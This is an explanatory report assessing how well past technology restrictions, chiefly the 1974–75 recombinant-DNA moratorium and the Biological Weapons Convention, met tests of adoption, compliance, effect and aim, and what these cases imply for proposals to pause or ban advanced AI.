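# How often technology moratoria and restriction agreements have worked, and what that implies for restricting AI

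## What is being counted when a technology restriction is said to succeed?

A technology restriction is any rule or agreement meant to stop or limit the development, spread or use of a technology. Scientists, legislatures and groups of states have restricted things as different as refrigerator gases, germ weapons and cloned embryos. Since 2023, a growing number of people have wanted to restrict artificial intelligence (AI). In March of that year, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down, including his own company.

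Nobody has yet restrained AI on that scale, so both sides of the debate argue from older technologies. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global halt, argues in its *Theory of Change* that a treaty can ban superhuman AI because treaties banned blinding lasers and CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, also cites the ozone treaty, along with the Biological Weapons Convention and a United Nations declaration on human cloning.

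Sceptics often cite the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built biological weapons on a massive scale. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) uses this example against proposals for AI bans. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) generalises from it, arguing that states cheat on their commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, so an AI treaty would constrain the United States and leave its rivals free.

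The campaigners count the Biological Weapons Convention as a success because Cold War enemies managed to negotiate and ratify it. Thierer counts it as a failure because the Soviet Union then ran a secret biological weapons program. Both are right about the facts, but they mean different things by a treaty that "worked". Anyone counting past successes has to settle that meaning first.

### From past cases to a probability

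Suppose a family orders a new kitchen and the builder promises to finish in six weeks. Twenty other households on the street have had kitchens built, and six of those kitchens were ready on time. The twenty kitchens are the *reference class*, the set of past cases used for comparison. The *base rate* is the share of those cases that had a given outcome, here 6 in 20, or 30%. Before the family has met the builder or read the contract, 30% is a sensible *prior*, the probability they give to their own kitchen being ready on time before they know the particulars. If they then learn that the cabinets are already in the builder's warehouse, they should raise that probability.

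The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on which kitchens the family counts and what they mean by "on time". If they had counted only this builder's last ten kitchens, they might have found eight on time and started from 80%. "On time" could mean when the sink works or when the last tile is on the wall.

Writers on AI make the same choices, usually without saying so. PauseAI draws its precedents from a very wide class of global agreements that includes the abolition of slavery. Thierer prefers arms control and points to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which more than thirty states, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign. People who start from the abolition of slavery will have different priors about restricting AI than people who start from landmines, even before they consider AI itself.

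A single case shows that something can happen, but not how often. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed AI treaty, presents the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties and the ozone treaty as evidence that people have done similar things to some extent, not as a promise that all will be fine. Likewise, the large Soviet breach proves that a state can sign a ban and ignore it, but doesn't establish how often states do.

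### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ in whom they bind, and in what exactly they forbid, and these differences affect how they fail.

A *moratorium* is a restriction meant to be temporary, usually to buy time for assessing risks or writing rules. In a voluntary moratorium, people choose to stop, and no law punishes those who continue. The 2023 open letter called for one. Governments can also stop voluntarily, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in 1985 when he halted Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to agree. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, studied that decision and two other one-sided steps by the superpowers. It found such steps typically more flexible than treaties and quick to carry out, but concedes that three American and Soviet cases are a narrow base for general lessons.

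A temporary restriction can still be compulsory, however. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed halting the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years. To enforce the halt, factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Other restrictions would end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, describes a call he signed to prohibit superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) until scientists agree that developers can build it safely and the public consents. This would be a moratorium if both conditions were eventually met, and otherwise a permanent ban.

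A national ban applies only within one country. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence and then build a coalition of states around that ban. A single country can act quickly because it doesn't have to wait for others to agree. But the major AI developers are in the United States and China, and a British law alone would leave most of them unaffected, which is presumably why Browne treats it as a first step.

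It is easy to confuse treaties that ban possession of a technology, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, with treaties that ban its use but not possession. The blinding-laser agreement that PauseAI cites forbids using such weapons or transferring them to others, but not owning them. The difference matters for *verification*, which is how parties find out whether others comply. A laboratory would be much easier to hide than soldiers blinded by a laser. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the Convention has no formal process for inspections and that it took defectors to expose the Soviet programme.

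Other treaties permit a technology up to some quantity, as do the best-developed proposals for AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, describes a draft agreement under which an international body would monitor or forbid the training of models above certain thresholds of computation. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IV*, a version of the text, sets the thresholds. Developers could train freely with fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need the body's approval, and beyond 10²⁴ they would need a special exemption, approved by two thirds of its executive council.

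Negotiators can bargain over the level of a quantity limit, since few states will object to a ceiling above their own stock and below their rival's. According to CEPA, a Washington policy institute, China used to propose thresholds in conventional arms talks that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

Real agreements mix these types. The ozone treaty began with limited cuts and tightened them until most of the chemicals were gone, so it started as a quantity limit and ended close to a ban.

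### Four tests

"Success" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

A restriction can succeed in four senses. It succeeds in *adoption* if it came to bind the actors who mattered, in *compliance* if those bound by it kept to it, and in *effect* if behaviour differed from what it would have been without the restriction. It *achieves its aim* if what it was meant to prevent stayed prevented for as long as intended, so a moratorium planned for one year does not fail by ending after one year.

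An invented case shows how the tests can give different results. Ten countries fish the same sea, where the cod are dwindling. A new kind of net catches cod twice as fast, and the countries discuss banning it for a decade so that the stock can recover.

- Nine countries sign. The tenth, which owns half the boats, stays out. Nine signatures in ten look impressive, but the ban has failed on adoption.
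- All ten sign, and many captains go on using the net at night. The ban passes on adoption and fails on compliance.
- All ten sign and every captain obeys. The net, however, burns so much fuel that the captains were about to give it up anyway. Compliance is perfect and the effect is nil.
- The captains obey, and they would otherwise have used the net. They buy more boats, fish with the old nets, and the cod are gone by the sixth year. The ban changed behaviour and still missed its aim.

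A restriction can pass one of these tests without passing the one before it. The cod might recover because the water cooled, in which case the aim is achieved, but not because of the ban. A ban can also do a great deal of good even though some people break it. If 1,000 boats would have used the net and 200 use it illegally, compliance is poor, but the ban has still stopped the other 800 from using it. So a sceptic can't conclude from a proven breach alone that a treaty was useless, nor can an advocate conclude from a good outcome alone that it succeeded.

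Nobody can observe the 1,000 in that example. It is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened without the restriction, and measuring the restriction's effect requires one. Comparing before with after is a poor substitute. Suppose 1,000 boats used the net in the year before the ban and 200 in the year after. The number fell by 800, but if rising fuel prices alone would have reduced it to 300, the ban accounts for only 100 of that drop. Researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, for instance from the trend before the restriction, from places it did not cover, or from a model of the world without it.

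Writers disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has worked because they don't first define success. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, responds to the worry that great-power rivalry rules out an AI treaty by noting that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reaches the opposite verdict by counting nuclear states, with five recognised powers when the treaty was ratified and four newcomers since.

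Neither number measures the treaty's effect. Twenty-five years of Miotti's record had already passed when the treaty came into force, so something else must have kept the peace for at least that long. The Free Beacon's four newcomers would be a bad result if no other country had wanted the bomb and a very good one if twenty had. The article does offer a rival explanation for the other countries' restraint, that American allies felt protected by the United States. This is the right kind of argument, but the article doesn't estimate how many states would have armed themselves without the treaty. It is also unclear which test the four newcomers bear on. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined and later announced that it was leaving, so most of the failure the Free Beacon describes is a failure of adoption.

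Miotti and the Free Beacon also disagree, without noticing, about what the treaty was for. Its drafters set out to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. Preventing nuclear war was an aim that others ascribed to it afterwards, or at most a hope behind it. Later writers often ascribe new aims to a restriction, which can make it look more or less successful than it was. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* credits the ozone treaty and its consequences with averting roughly 2.5°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with a world without the controls. That may be an enormous benefit, but it is weak evidence of how often restrictions do what their makers intend, since governments signed the treaty to protect the ozone layer. A base rate should judge each restriction by the aim its parties declared at the time, with unplanned benefits and disappointments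 recorded separately.

### Why the count matters

*Efficacy* is the fraction by which a restriction reduces the probability of the harm it targets. For example, if a disaster has a 10% chance without the restriction and a 6% chance with it, efficacy is 40%. A restriction has drawbacks whether or not its efficacy is high, and Thierer's list of them includes lost products, higher prices and fewer jobs. A precaution with serious drawbacks is therefore worth less if it is unlikely to work, however bad the harm.

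In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group behind the chip proposal, who support a pause, address the objection that regulation is unlikely to be effective and that even a feasible pause would not last while the United States and China fear falling behind each other. They reply that so few firms can supply the machines and materials for advanced chips that states could sustain a pause for a decade or more. How much weight this reply should carry depends partly on how likely a lasting pause seemed beforehand.

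### The five cases

Five restrictions come up again and again in these arguments, and they cover most of the types described above.

- The recombinant-DNA moratorium began in July 1974, when a group of biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that join DNA from different organisms, and lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalled in the debate over Amodei's appeal.
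- The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began to sign in 1972 and which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.
- The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits, which its members later tightened, on the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.
- The nuclear test bans include a treaty of 1963 against tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, whose negotiation Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, mines for warnings about AI, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.
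- The bans on human cloning are mostly national laws, many of them passed after the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, together with the United Nations declaration of 2005.

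## Did the recombinant-DNA moratorium of 1974–75 achieve its aim?

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed a practical way to copy it. They spliced a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that multiplies inside a bacterium, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Whenever the bacterium divided, it copied the foreign gene along with its own, so biologists could grow as much of that gene as they needed.

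The use of *E. coli* caused alarm because the bacterium lives in human intestines and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If an altered strain escaped from a laboratory, its new genes might spread among people and animals. Biologists feared that the experiments might turn harmless microbes into ones that resisted antibiotics, made poisons or caused cancer.

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had faced this worry before. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan prepared for a US bioethics commission, recounts that in 1970 Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The next year, a biologist who had heard of the plan telephoned to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment. By 1974 his restraint was no longer enough. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were asking for plasmids, and some wanted to try the kind of tumour-virus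 experiment Berg had given up.

### What the letter asked for

In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked only that scientists carefully weigh experiments with ordinary animal DNA, so the moratorium never covered the whole field.

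The eleven signatories wanted the pause to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the following year. They acknowledged that the risk was potential, not demonstrated, since hardly any experimental data existed.

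### From a pause to a set of rules

About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975, most of them molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and sixteen reporters. They still had very little data. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted everyone to get on with their experiments. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that Watson heckled the meeting, complaining that nobody could even measure the risks.

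Participants at the Asilomar conference decided that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
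| Low | Joining DNA from harmless species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or from animal viruses | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air |

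The weakened bacteria mattered most because a strain that can't survive outside the laboratory is much less dangerous if a careless worker lets it past the air lock. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, though researchers were still developing them when the conference ended. A few experiments stayed off limits. Scientists were not to copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copy genes for toxins, or grow more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

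The NIH committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules on the day the conference closed. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which bound laboratories that received NIH money. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research in the late 1970s, but none became law.

The guidelines soon became looser. In his memoir, Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, dates their revision to 1976–78 and the winding down of the affair to 1979–81. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by the twentieth anniversary of Asilomar, most recombinant-DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them.

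The rules loosened because the danger proved much smaller than people had feared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years and not one documented hazard to public health. Either the precautions worked, or there was little to guard against. The second explanation is more likely, because if containment had been preventing serious harm, accidents should have appeared as the rules loosened and the experiments multiplied. This reasoning is weaker for dangerous pathogens, which laboratories still handle under strict containment. For other experiments, the pause probably averted very little harm. It may still have been a sensible precaution, given what biologists knew in 1974, but we can't infer from thirty safe years that it prevented an epidemic.

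### How well scientists kept to it

Berg writes that scientists universally observed the moratorium, even though many of them disliked it, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. But Berg organised the pause, so he is not a neutral witness. Cook-Deegan claims only that no violations are known. Nobody can say more than that, because nobody inspected laboratories in 1974 and 1975. Still, biologists had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret, because scientists get credit by publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach.

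The best-documented laboratory breach came two years later, under the NIH guidelines. In early 1977 several groups were racing to copy the rat gene for insulin. Researchers at UCSF wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, which was easier to work with than the older ones. Under the guidelines, the NIH committee had to approve a plasmid and the NIH director then had to certify it before anyone could use it. In mid-January the committee gave pBR322 provisional approval and asked for more safety data. UCSF heard the news by telephone, and Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, started work, apparently believing that the committee's approval was enough.

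Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent at first, and nobody in the later litigation disputed that. But by his account, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the director had not certified pBR322, and on 2 March he confirmed that he had the gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, then repeated the work with a certified plasmid. UCSF announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt. The second plasmid was technically inferior to pBR322, which the NIH certified in July, and later data showed that it was also less safe, so in this instance the rules delayed the work without making it safer.

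The public learned of the breach only when the journal *Science* reported it on 30 September. The following month, the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly, since similar experiments were taking a Harvard group considerably longer. A Senate hearing followed in November. Years later, a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly revealed facts that the original investigations had missed.

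These events came after the moratorium had ended, so they don't count against compliance with it. They do make "no known violations" weaker evidence of compliance. The UCSF laboratory's breach stayed out of the newspapers for about seven months, even though written rules and an oversight committee were in place. The moratorium had neither and lasted only seven months, so a violation could have stayed unreported until after it ended.

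### Why a small community could be held to a pause

In 1974 only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the experiments, according to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025). Their leaders knew one another, and Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the method, both signed the letter. Cohen's laboratory was also a source of the plasmids that other researchers wanted, so a biologist who wanted to ignore the pause might have had to ask one of its signatories for materials.

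Scientists also feared that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if they did not restrain themselves. Lawyers warned them of this at Asilomar, as one participant recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). The fear was realistic, since the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard, later imposed a temporary moratorium of its own. Cook-Deegan thinks that worry about the hazards drove compliance at first, and that researchers then realized a breach could lose them the public's trust.

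The NIH could enforce its later rules by withholding grants, which most academic biologists depended on. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who thought the dangers imaginary, lost access to his recombinant-DNA grants for five months in the late 1970s while officials investigated missing paperwork, though they found that his laboratory had followed the guidelines. Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, deliberately broke the guidelines in 1980 by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. During the moratorium, the NIH had not yet written any rules, so peer pressure must have been the main reason scientists complied.

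The pause was also short, and everyone expected the research to resume. Cook-Deegan compares the scientists to racing drivers, who will hold position for a few laps under a caution flag but wouldn't accept a permanent limit on their engines. He suspects that breaches would have become more common if the rules had been more burdensome or had lost their scientific basis.

These conditions have not lasted. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan quoted by Michigan Public, says control was possible because a "very tiny number" of people worked in the field. The tools have since become cheap and widespread, and he finds it hard to imagine another such meeting.

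### What the conference left out

The participants at Asilomar discussed accidents but not deliberate misuse, the genetic modification of people or who would own the results. Cobb writes that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and UCSF had quietly sought a patent on a key technique. He argues that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

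Berg and Singer answer that the organisers narrowed the agenda on purpose, because they had three days and applications such as gene therapy seemed speculative and far off. This defence is reasonable for gene therapy, though Cline's experiment came only five years later and the NIH committee built its review of such treatments only after that scandal. The defence is less convincing for weapons. According to Cobb, people at the meeting thought the new Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with the problem, while members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme. A discussion at Asilomar would hardly have stopped that programme, but the omission shows how little of the total risk the organisers set out to control.

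The narrow agenda of the 1975 meeting probably also made agreement possible. As Cobb observes, the meeting had one limited aim that a vote could settle. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 covered far more, including weapons, artificial cells, AI and the fair sharing of benefits. Its roughly 300 participants produced 27 separate appeals, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those present.

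Historians still disagree about what that vote achieved. Clark reports that Luis Campos, who helped to organise the anniversary, described three rival accounts of Asilomar in his opening address: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of good science, and an elite's attempt to avoid outside control. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the lasting legacy was this approach to self-regulation, not the particular rules. Cobb also thinks that the scientists accepted reform because they feared harsher federal regulation, which supports the critics of elite control on the question of motive. But a restriction can work even if people adopt it for selfish reasons, and an industry that fears legislation may restrain itself more reliably than one that doesn't.

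### Later pauses in biology

Biologists have tried the same approach several times since. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, to give governments time to consider the risks. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, once several countries had settled their rules. The United States had not yet settled its own, so researchers with American funding had to wait a little longer.

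The flu pause resembled the 1974 moratorium in most respects, since in both cases a small group of specialists stopped work, waited for rules and then resumed. But the two flu experiments that had caused the alarm were already complete, and journals published both in full during the pause, so it delayed further work without keeping the original results from spreading.

The US government imposed the next pause itself in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause allowed exemptions and covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier to transmit through the air between mammals. In December 2017 the government replaced it with a special review of the riskiest proposals.

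A pause in American government funding could restrict only the laboratories that relied on that money, so those abroad or with private funding could continue. Cook-Deegan describes this happening with in vitro fertilisation. The government refused to fund the research from 1980 onwards, but private clinics carried on without government money, and officials lost the ability even to monitor them.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump went further, signing an executive order directing agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Such research at home was to be suspended until the government had written a new policy. The order also called for a plan to deal with research that receives no federal money, which the 2014 pause had not covered. The domestic suspension is a moratorium in the ordinary sense, but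 the foreign funding cut-off has no planned end, so it works more like a ban.

The proposed restriction on mirror life is more demanding than any of these pauses. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed versions, like gloves, and life on Earth uses only one version of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread with few natural enemies. They urged researchers not to build one and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell herself.

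Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, and the group thought the ability was probably at least a decade away, so the restriction is easy to obey for now. Cobb considers this the right moment to act because large commercial interests have not yet formed around the technology. But the absence of mirror bacteria today is not evidence of whether the appeal works. The appeal will be tested when a laboratory could build one and has a reason to try. The scientists of 1974 gave up experiments they could have started the same week, but only for a few months, whereas supporters of the mirror-life proposal are asking their successors to hold back indefinitely.

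### The moratorium against the four tests

The moratorium did well on adoption. It reached the few laboratories that could do the work, including those of the method's inventors, and the histories contain no example of a capable group openly refusing. This assessment applies only to open science, because the moratorium did not cover secret military research.

Compliance was probably very good. The evidence is the silence of the record, supported by the scientists' poor prospects of publishing a forbidden result.

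The moratorium had a small effect. Requests for plasmids show that some researchers had been about to attempt the experiments that the letter named, and they waited. A few of them might have held back anyway, as Berg had done in 1971, but nobody has estimated how many. The moratorium probably delayed two types of experiment by months and then led to more careful work under the rules.

The moratorium achieved its aim either fully or partly, depending on which part of the letter defines that aim. The signatories wanted time for an international meeting and for guidelines, and they got both. They also wanted the pause to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or could prevent the molecules from spreading. Here the result was mixed, since the Asilomar conference lifted most of the pause while the hazards were almost as uncertain as before and the safest bacteria were still in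 development. Elsewhere in the letter, though, the signatories asked only for attempts to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions", which Asilomar provided. The moratorium therefore counts as a success, but it was a short voluntary pause whose organisers always meant to resume the work. It provides almost no evidence about how often people can hold back a technology for decades, because nobody in 1974 was trying to do that.

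## Did the Biological Weapons Convention end biological weapons programmes?

Governments that join the Biological Weapons Convention promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, a kind of restraint that the biologists of 1974 never attempted. The convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference closed, so there are now more than fifty years of evidence about how well such a promise holds.

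### What the convention forbids

Biological weapons deliberately spread disease using bacteria, viruses or other microbes, or toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of these weapons, according to *Biological Weapons*, a page from the UN disarmament centre UNRCPD. States could still legally build an arsenal. The convention closed that gap, and *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN disarmament office UNODA, describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

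The drafters defined the ban by purpose, using a rule called the *general-purpose criterion*. Members may not hold microbes or toxins of types, or in quantities, that have no peaceful or protective justification. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a flask of anthrax bacteria, but it would struggle to justify a tonne. A list of forbidden germs would have caused trouble for vaccine makers, who need to handle dangerous microbes, and it would have gone out of date. The rule covers even organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972, because it applies regardless of a microbe's origin or how it was made.

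Legal and illegal biological work can look the same. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that hardly any equipment is useful only for a biological attack. The U.S. State Department's yearly review of arms control compliance (2025) says the department has difficulty telling some of Iran's medical research and drug production from work that the convention forbids.

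The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia lodged the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an inquiry. Since 1987 members have also agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but no international body checks whether the declarations are true. According to the State Department, just over 110 of the 186 members sent one in 2024.

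### An arsenal the United States had already given up

US President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, and a few months later he extended the renunciation to toxins. The military had destroyed the stocks by 1973, before the Senate approved the convention in December 1974.

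Nixon's advisers had several reasons for giving up biological weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and commanders had little use for a weapon that takes days to work and depends on the wind. Germ weapons were also cheap, so if they became accepted, poorer states might acquire something that could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. The United States therefore had more to lose from their spread than to gain from keeping its own. Domestic politics mattered as well, because Americans were protesting against the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial.

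The biological weapons Nixon gave up were potentially effective, though. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a germ cloud could infect people across a very large area. Such weapons were of little value to a country with a nuclear arsenal, but they could still be valuable to those without one.

The convention therefore can't be credited with the destruction of the American arsenal. Britain, which wrote the first draft, had already dropped its own offensive programme in the 1950s. Nixon endorsed the British draft in the same announcement, so the prospect of a treaty may have made his decision easier, but he did not wait for one or ask the Soviet Union for anything in return.

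The treaty may have made Nixon's policy more permanent. A later president could have reversed the policy with a signature, whereas leaving a treaty is public and awkward. The United States did not rebuild its arsenal even after it learned, around 1990, how extensively the Soviet Union had violated the convention. This is weak evidence that the convention restrained the United States, because the country's 1969 reasons for giving up the weapons still applied.

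### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. It signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme. Leading Soviet biologists had persuaded the government that the new genetics could produce better weapons, and in 1973 it began setting up Biopreparat, officially a civilian enterprise that made vaccines and drugs. When Berg and his colleagues asked the world's scientists in 1974 not to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, Biopreparat was being built partly to create resistant strains of the bacteria that cause plague and other lethal diseases.

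The Ministry of Defence set the requirements and paid for much of the work, and Biopreparat's institutes did the research. An institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, worked on bacteria. Another, Vector in Siberia, worked on viruses, including smallpox. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan prepared to produce anthrax in bulk. Biopreparat also made real medicines, which gave it a legitimate reason to own fermenters and employ microbiologists.

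Biopreparat probably employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, and estimates for the whole Soviet programme, including army laboratories and institutes under other ministries, reach 60,000 or 65,000. These figures rely heavily on the recollections of former officials, and weapons workers are hard to separate from people who made ordinary drugs. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, claimed that the Stepnogorsk plant could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in about 220 days. He was describing wartime capacity, not a stockpile, and a state that plans to fill its weapons only when war approaches has much less to hide.

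Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the United States had hidden its biological weapons programme instead of ending it. They were wrong, but without inspections the Americans had no good way to convince them.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city in the Urals. The laboratory belonged to the military side of the programme, not to Biopreparat. According to Alibek, who heard the story second-hand, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it.

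At least 66 people died. Other counts give 68, and Alibek put the toll at 105. Nobody can determine the exact number because the KGB, the Soviet security service, took the hospital records.

Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, a clever explanation because anthrax infects livestock in the region and people do catch it from bad meat. The United States suspected a weapons laboratory and raised the matter in 1980, but the Soviet account lasted for more than a decade. In the 1980s Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had argued for the American renunciation, found it plausible.

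Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. These showed that the victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them in bad meat. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran downwind from the laboratory. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away.

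It took a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, to expose Biopreparat. He ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, and he described the programme after fleeing to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet government in private, and in April 1992 Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union, one of the three states entrusted with the treaty text, had been violating the convention since it came into force.

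The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in January 1984, according to the State Department, but Biopreparat kept growing.

### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so it was not yet a full member during most of its weapons programme. It began serious work in 1985, and by 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and toxins. UN inspectors had powers that no ordinary treaty gives, but they still needed four years to get Iraq to admit to the programme. Their best clue was that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use.

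South Africa became a full member in 1975, and its apartheid government started a secret biological weapons programme in 1981. The programme was small, produced mainly poisons for assassinations, and ended in the 1990s along with apartheid. A simple count of violators gives the two breaches equal weight, even though the two governments had very different aims.

### Programmes before and after 1975

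Governments hide these programmes, so every count is uncertain. The open literature supports claims that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had one in the past century. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, counts at least 12. Much of the gap probably comes from different standards of proof.

The number of biological weapons programmes running at any one time rose from zero in 1920 to a peak of possibly eight in 1990, fifteen years after the convention took effect. This is evidence against the claim that the treaty ended such programmes, but it does not show that the treaty was useless. Far more countries had the necessary biology in 1990 than in 1970, and without a treaty there might have been fifteen programmes instead of eight. Most of the programmes that did exist were small and crude, and many did not last long.

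The mix of countries with offensive programmes also changed. The United States, Britain, Canada and France had all run them before 1975, but no Western democracy is known to have done so since. The well-documented programmes after that date belonged to the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa.

The State Department's 2025 review, which covers events up to the end of 2024, examines four members.

| Country | Joined | American assessment |
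|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1975, as the Soviet Union | Has an offensive programme and is in violation |
| North Korea | 1987 | Has an offensive programme and is in violation |
| China | 1984 | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s and has not shown that it dismantled it; current toxin research raises concern |
| Iran | 1973 | Has not given up the intention to do offensive research; activities raise concern |

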